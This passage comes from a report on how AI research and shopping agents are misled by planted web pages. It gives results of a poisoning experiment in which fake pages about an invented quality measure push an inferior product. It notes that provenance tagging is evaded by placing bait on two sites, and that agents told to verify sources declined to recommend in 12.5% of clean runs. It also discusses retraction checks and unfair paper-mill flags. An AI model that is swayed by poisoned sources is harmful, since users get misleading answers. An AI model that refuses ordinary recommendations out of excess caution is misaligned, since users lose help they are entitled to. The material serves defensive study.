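The researchers tested the method on shopping questions rather than academic ones. They invented five products in each of 20 categories and built a closed collection of web pages about them, so nothing went onto the public web. One product in each category was clearly the best, and the agents always chose it when there was no attack. The attack consisted of pages about a made-up measure of quality that ranked the third-best product first.

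The experiment tested Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 in 3,520 runs, some without any defence. The agents recommended the attacker's product in 16% of reports when each category had 18 genuine pages and in 28% when it had only six. Pages that simply called the product the best succeeded in 0% and 6% of reports, respectively.

The table shows the main results for the defences, pooled over Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each figure is based on 160 runs. The last column measures report quality by whether the agent still found the best product when nobody was attacking it.

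| Defence | Attack succeeds | Attack with bait on two sites succeeds | Best product chosen without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 18.8% | 100% |
| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 17.5% | 100% |
| Instruction to verify claims | 8.8% | 6.9% | 86.2% |

Tagging prevented 8 of 32 successful attacks, did not measurably harm the reports, and increased the text the models processed by only about 1%. But it was triggered in only 21% of the attacked runs. The agents often found the planted pages in their first, general search, before they had any unusual term to look up.

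When the attacker put bait on two sites, tagging reduced successful attacks only from 30 to 28, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The software treated the term as independently supported because two sites mentioned it, so a forger can defeat the method by adding one more website.

Telling the agents to cross-check sources stopped more attacks, but partly because the agents made fewer recommendations. Even without an attack, they declined to choose a product in 12.5% of runs. Two other defences had no effect on the attack's success rate. One looked for hidden commands to the AI, which these pages didn't contain, and the other blocked searches that strayed too far from the original question.

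Provenance tagging would probably not have stopped bixonimania, because the blog posts and the preprints were on different websites. The software also recognises only acronyms and capitalised multi-word phrases as new terms, so it might have missed the disease's name.

Luo and colleagues suggest looking for stronger signs of independence, such as links between publishers, the history of a page and the date it first appeared. This approach may work better for academic papers than for shopping pages, because many papers have a DOI with a registration date that the author can't change. Those dates exposed the Zenodo papers credited to Elena Vasquez and others. An agent could treat 50 papers as a single source if they were all registered in the same month, in the same nonexistent journal.

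A search history also doesn't show which source the agent relied on for a particular sentence. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that research agents should store links between each important claim and the evidence for and against it. If a journal later retracted a source, the developer could find and correct the affected sentences. Rasheed and colleagues also warn that a second agent reviewing a report often sees only the evidence the first one used, much like the second agent in Zhu's experiment.

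### Pasted text, uploaded files and citations in prompts

A user may paste three paragraphs of a paper into a prompt without the title, authors or DOI that these checks need. The assistant can search for a distinctive sentence, but finding no match is only weak evidence of forgery, because the text may be behind a paywall or be the user's own draft. It is often quicker to ask the user where the text came from.

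Uploaded files usually contain more information, but assistants don't always use it. When Tay uploaded a retracted paper and asked for a summary, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM gave no warning, even when the copy had "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages. Scite's assistant, Elicit and SciSpace did no better. At least some of the tools could recognise the stamp if Tay asked directly whether the journal had retracted the paper.

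These were 2025 versions, and current models may read such stamps more reliably. But a copy downloaded before the retraction has no stamp. Tay recommends that the software extract the DOI from any uploaded PDF, look it up and warn the user if the paper has been retracted, which works just as well for these older copies. A forger could remove or change the DOI, but most people who upload a retracted paper presumably don't know about the retraction.

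Users may also quote a fake because they suspect it is one. If a careful user pastes an abstract and asks whether it looks like paper-mill work, a filter that blocks the text would prevent the assistant from answering. The assistant should report the result of its check and then discuss the document.

Alarms may be more accurate in such conversations because the share of fakes is probably higher. If half of the cancer abstracts that suspicious users paste are fake, 96% of the BMJ classifier's alarms would be correct, even at the lower specificity. But about 12% of the abstracts it didn't flag would also be fake, so the assistant shouldn't tell these users that a paper is safe just because the classifier didn't flag it.

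Checking a reference also doesn't reveal the user's purpose. Someone trying to persuade an assistant to answer a dangerous question can cite a real paper as easily as an invented one. A user who cites a nonexistent paper may have copied the reference from a website or another chatbot. Real citations also misled the models in AuthorityBench, so removing fabricated ones would leave much of the problem unsolved.

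An existence check therefore helps establish whether a study is real, but it should not influence whether the assistant trusts the user with dangerous information.

### Unfair flags and the case for labels

False alarms don't affect all researchers equally. The BMJ classifier flagged 36% of cancer papers from China, a high share from Iran, and 13% to 16% from Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Pakistan and Malaysia, but only 2% from the United States. Paper mills may be more common where universities reward publications heavily, but the classifier may also mistake some honest papers from these countries for mill products.

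Even if every flag the screening raised on US papers was wrong, the method would have wrongly flagged only about 2% of American authors' genuine papers. By the same reasoning, the false-alarm rate for Chinese authors could be as high as 36% or slightly more. The true rate is probably much lower, but nobody has measured it on a representative sample of Chinese papers.

Scancar and colleagues estimate that 30% of the flags are wrong if 10% of papers are fake. At that error rate, an assistant that hid all 261,245 flagged papers would hide about 78,000 genuine ones. Papers from China make up 68% of the flags, so most of the genuine papers hidden would probably be by Chinese researchers.

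Small journals face a similar problem when an assistant accepts only sources in selective databases. Elicit reports that the open catalogue OpenAlex lists more than 34,000 open-access journals, compared with about 7,000 in Scopus, and covers research from poorer countries better. Elicit uses OpenAlex, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. Some of the additional journals are questionable, but others are honest and publish in local languages or can't afford what the selective databases require. Elicit includes unranked journals in its results by default.

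Keenious boosts journals in a Norwegian index of scientific publications and says that unlisted ones get "no boost, but no penalty either". But in a ranked list, boosting one paper pushes another down, and an assistant that reads only the first ten results will miss the paper in eleventh place. Keenious partly compensates by also comparing citation counts within the same field and year, which should help papers in small fields.

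When a check is wrong, labelling a paper does less damage than blocking it, because the reader can still see the paper, read the reason for the warning and disagree. If an assistant silently removes a paper by mistake, neither the reader nor the author can find out. Blocking would also reward sabotage. The mill that planted fake contracts could have had thousands of innocent papers removed if assistants had relied on a list made from its adverts.

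Even a real retraction can need context. Third Iron makes LibKey, the service that supplies Covidence's alerts. The company's *About Article Retractions* notes that authors sometimes request a retraction because of an honest mistake. LibKey also marks papers that cite retracted work, but Third Iron stresses that these papers aren't necessarily flawed. An author may cite a retracted study to criticise it.

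The main objection to labels is that people and models can ignore them. Tay's tests show that assistants sometimes leave a warning from the search results out of their answers, and a hurried reader may skip one that does appear. An assistant has good reason to leave out a paper retracted for falsified data unless the user asks about it. The retraction record is reliable, and the risk of repeating a false medical claim outweighs the small risk of hiding a sound study. The same applies to a paper whose web address exactly matches that of a confirmed hijacked journal. A classifier's flag is much weaker evidence and doesn't justify removing a paper or publicly calling it suspicious.

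The wording of a label also affects how fair it is. ResearchRabbit's *Exploring article risk with Signals indicators* describes the four badges that the literature-mapping tool shows to paying users: no major risks found, caution, alert, and unable to check. "Unable to check" suits a small journal with incomplete records, because it doesn't present missing information as a sign of fraud. Users who have verified a paper themselves can also mute its warning without changing what their colleagues see.

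ResearchRabbit tells users that an article with no major risks "appears safe to use", although most paper-mill products have no retraction notice. A more accurate label would specify what the tool checked and when, such as "no retraction notice as of 5 December". Likewise, "this journal is not in Scopus" is more useful than "high risk" because it is a specific claim that an editor can confirm or correct and an honest author in Cairo or Lahore can answer.
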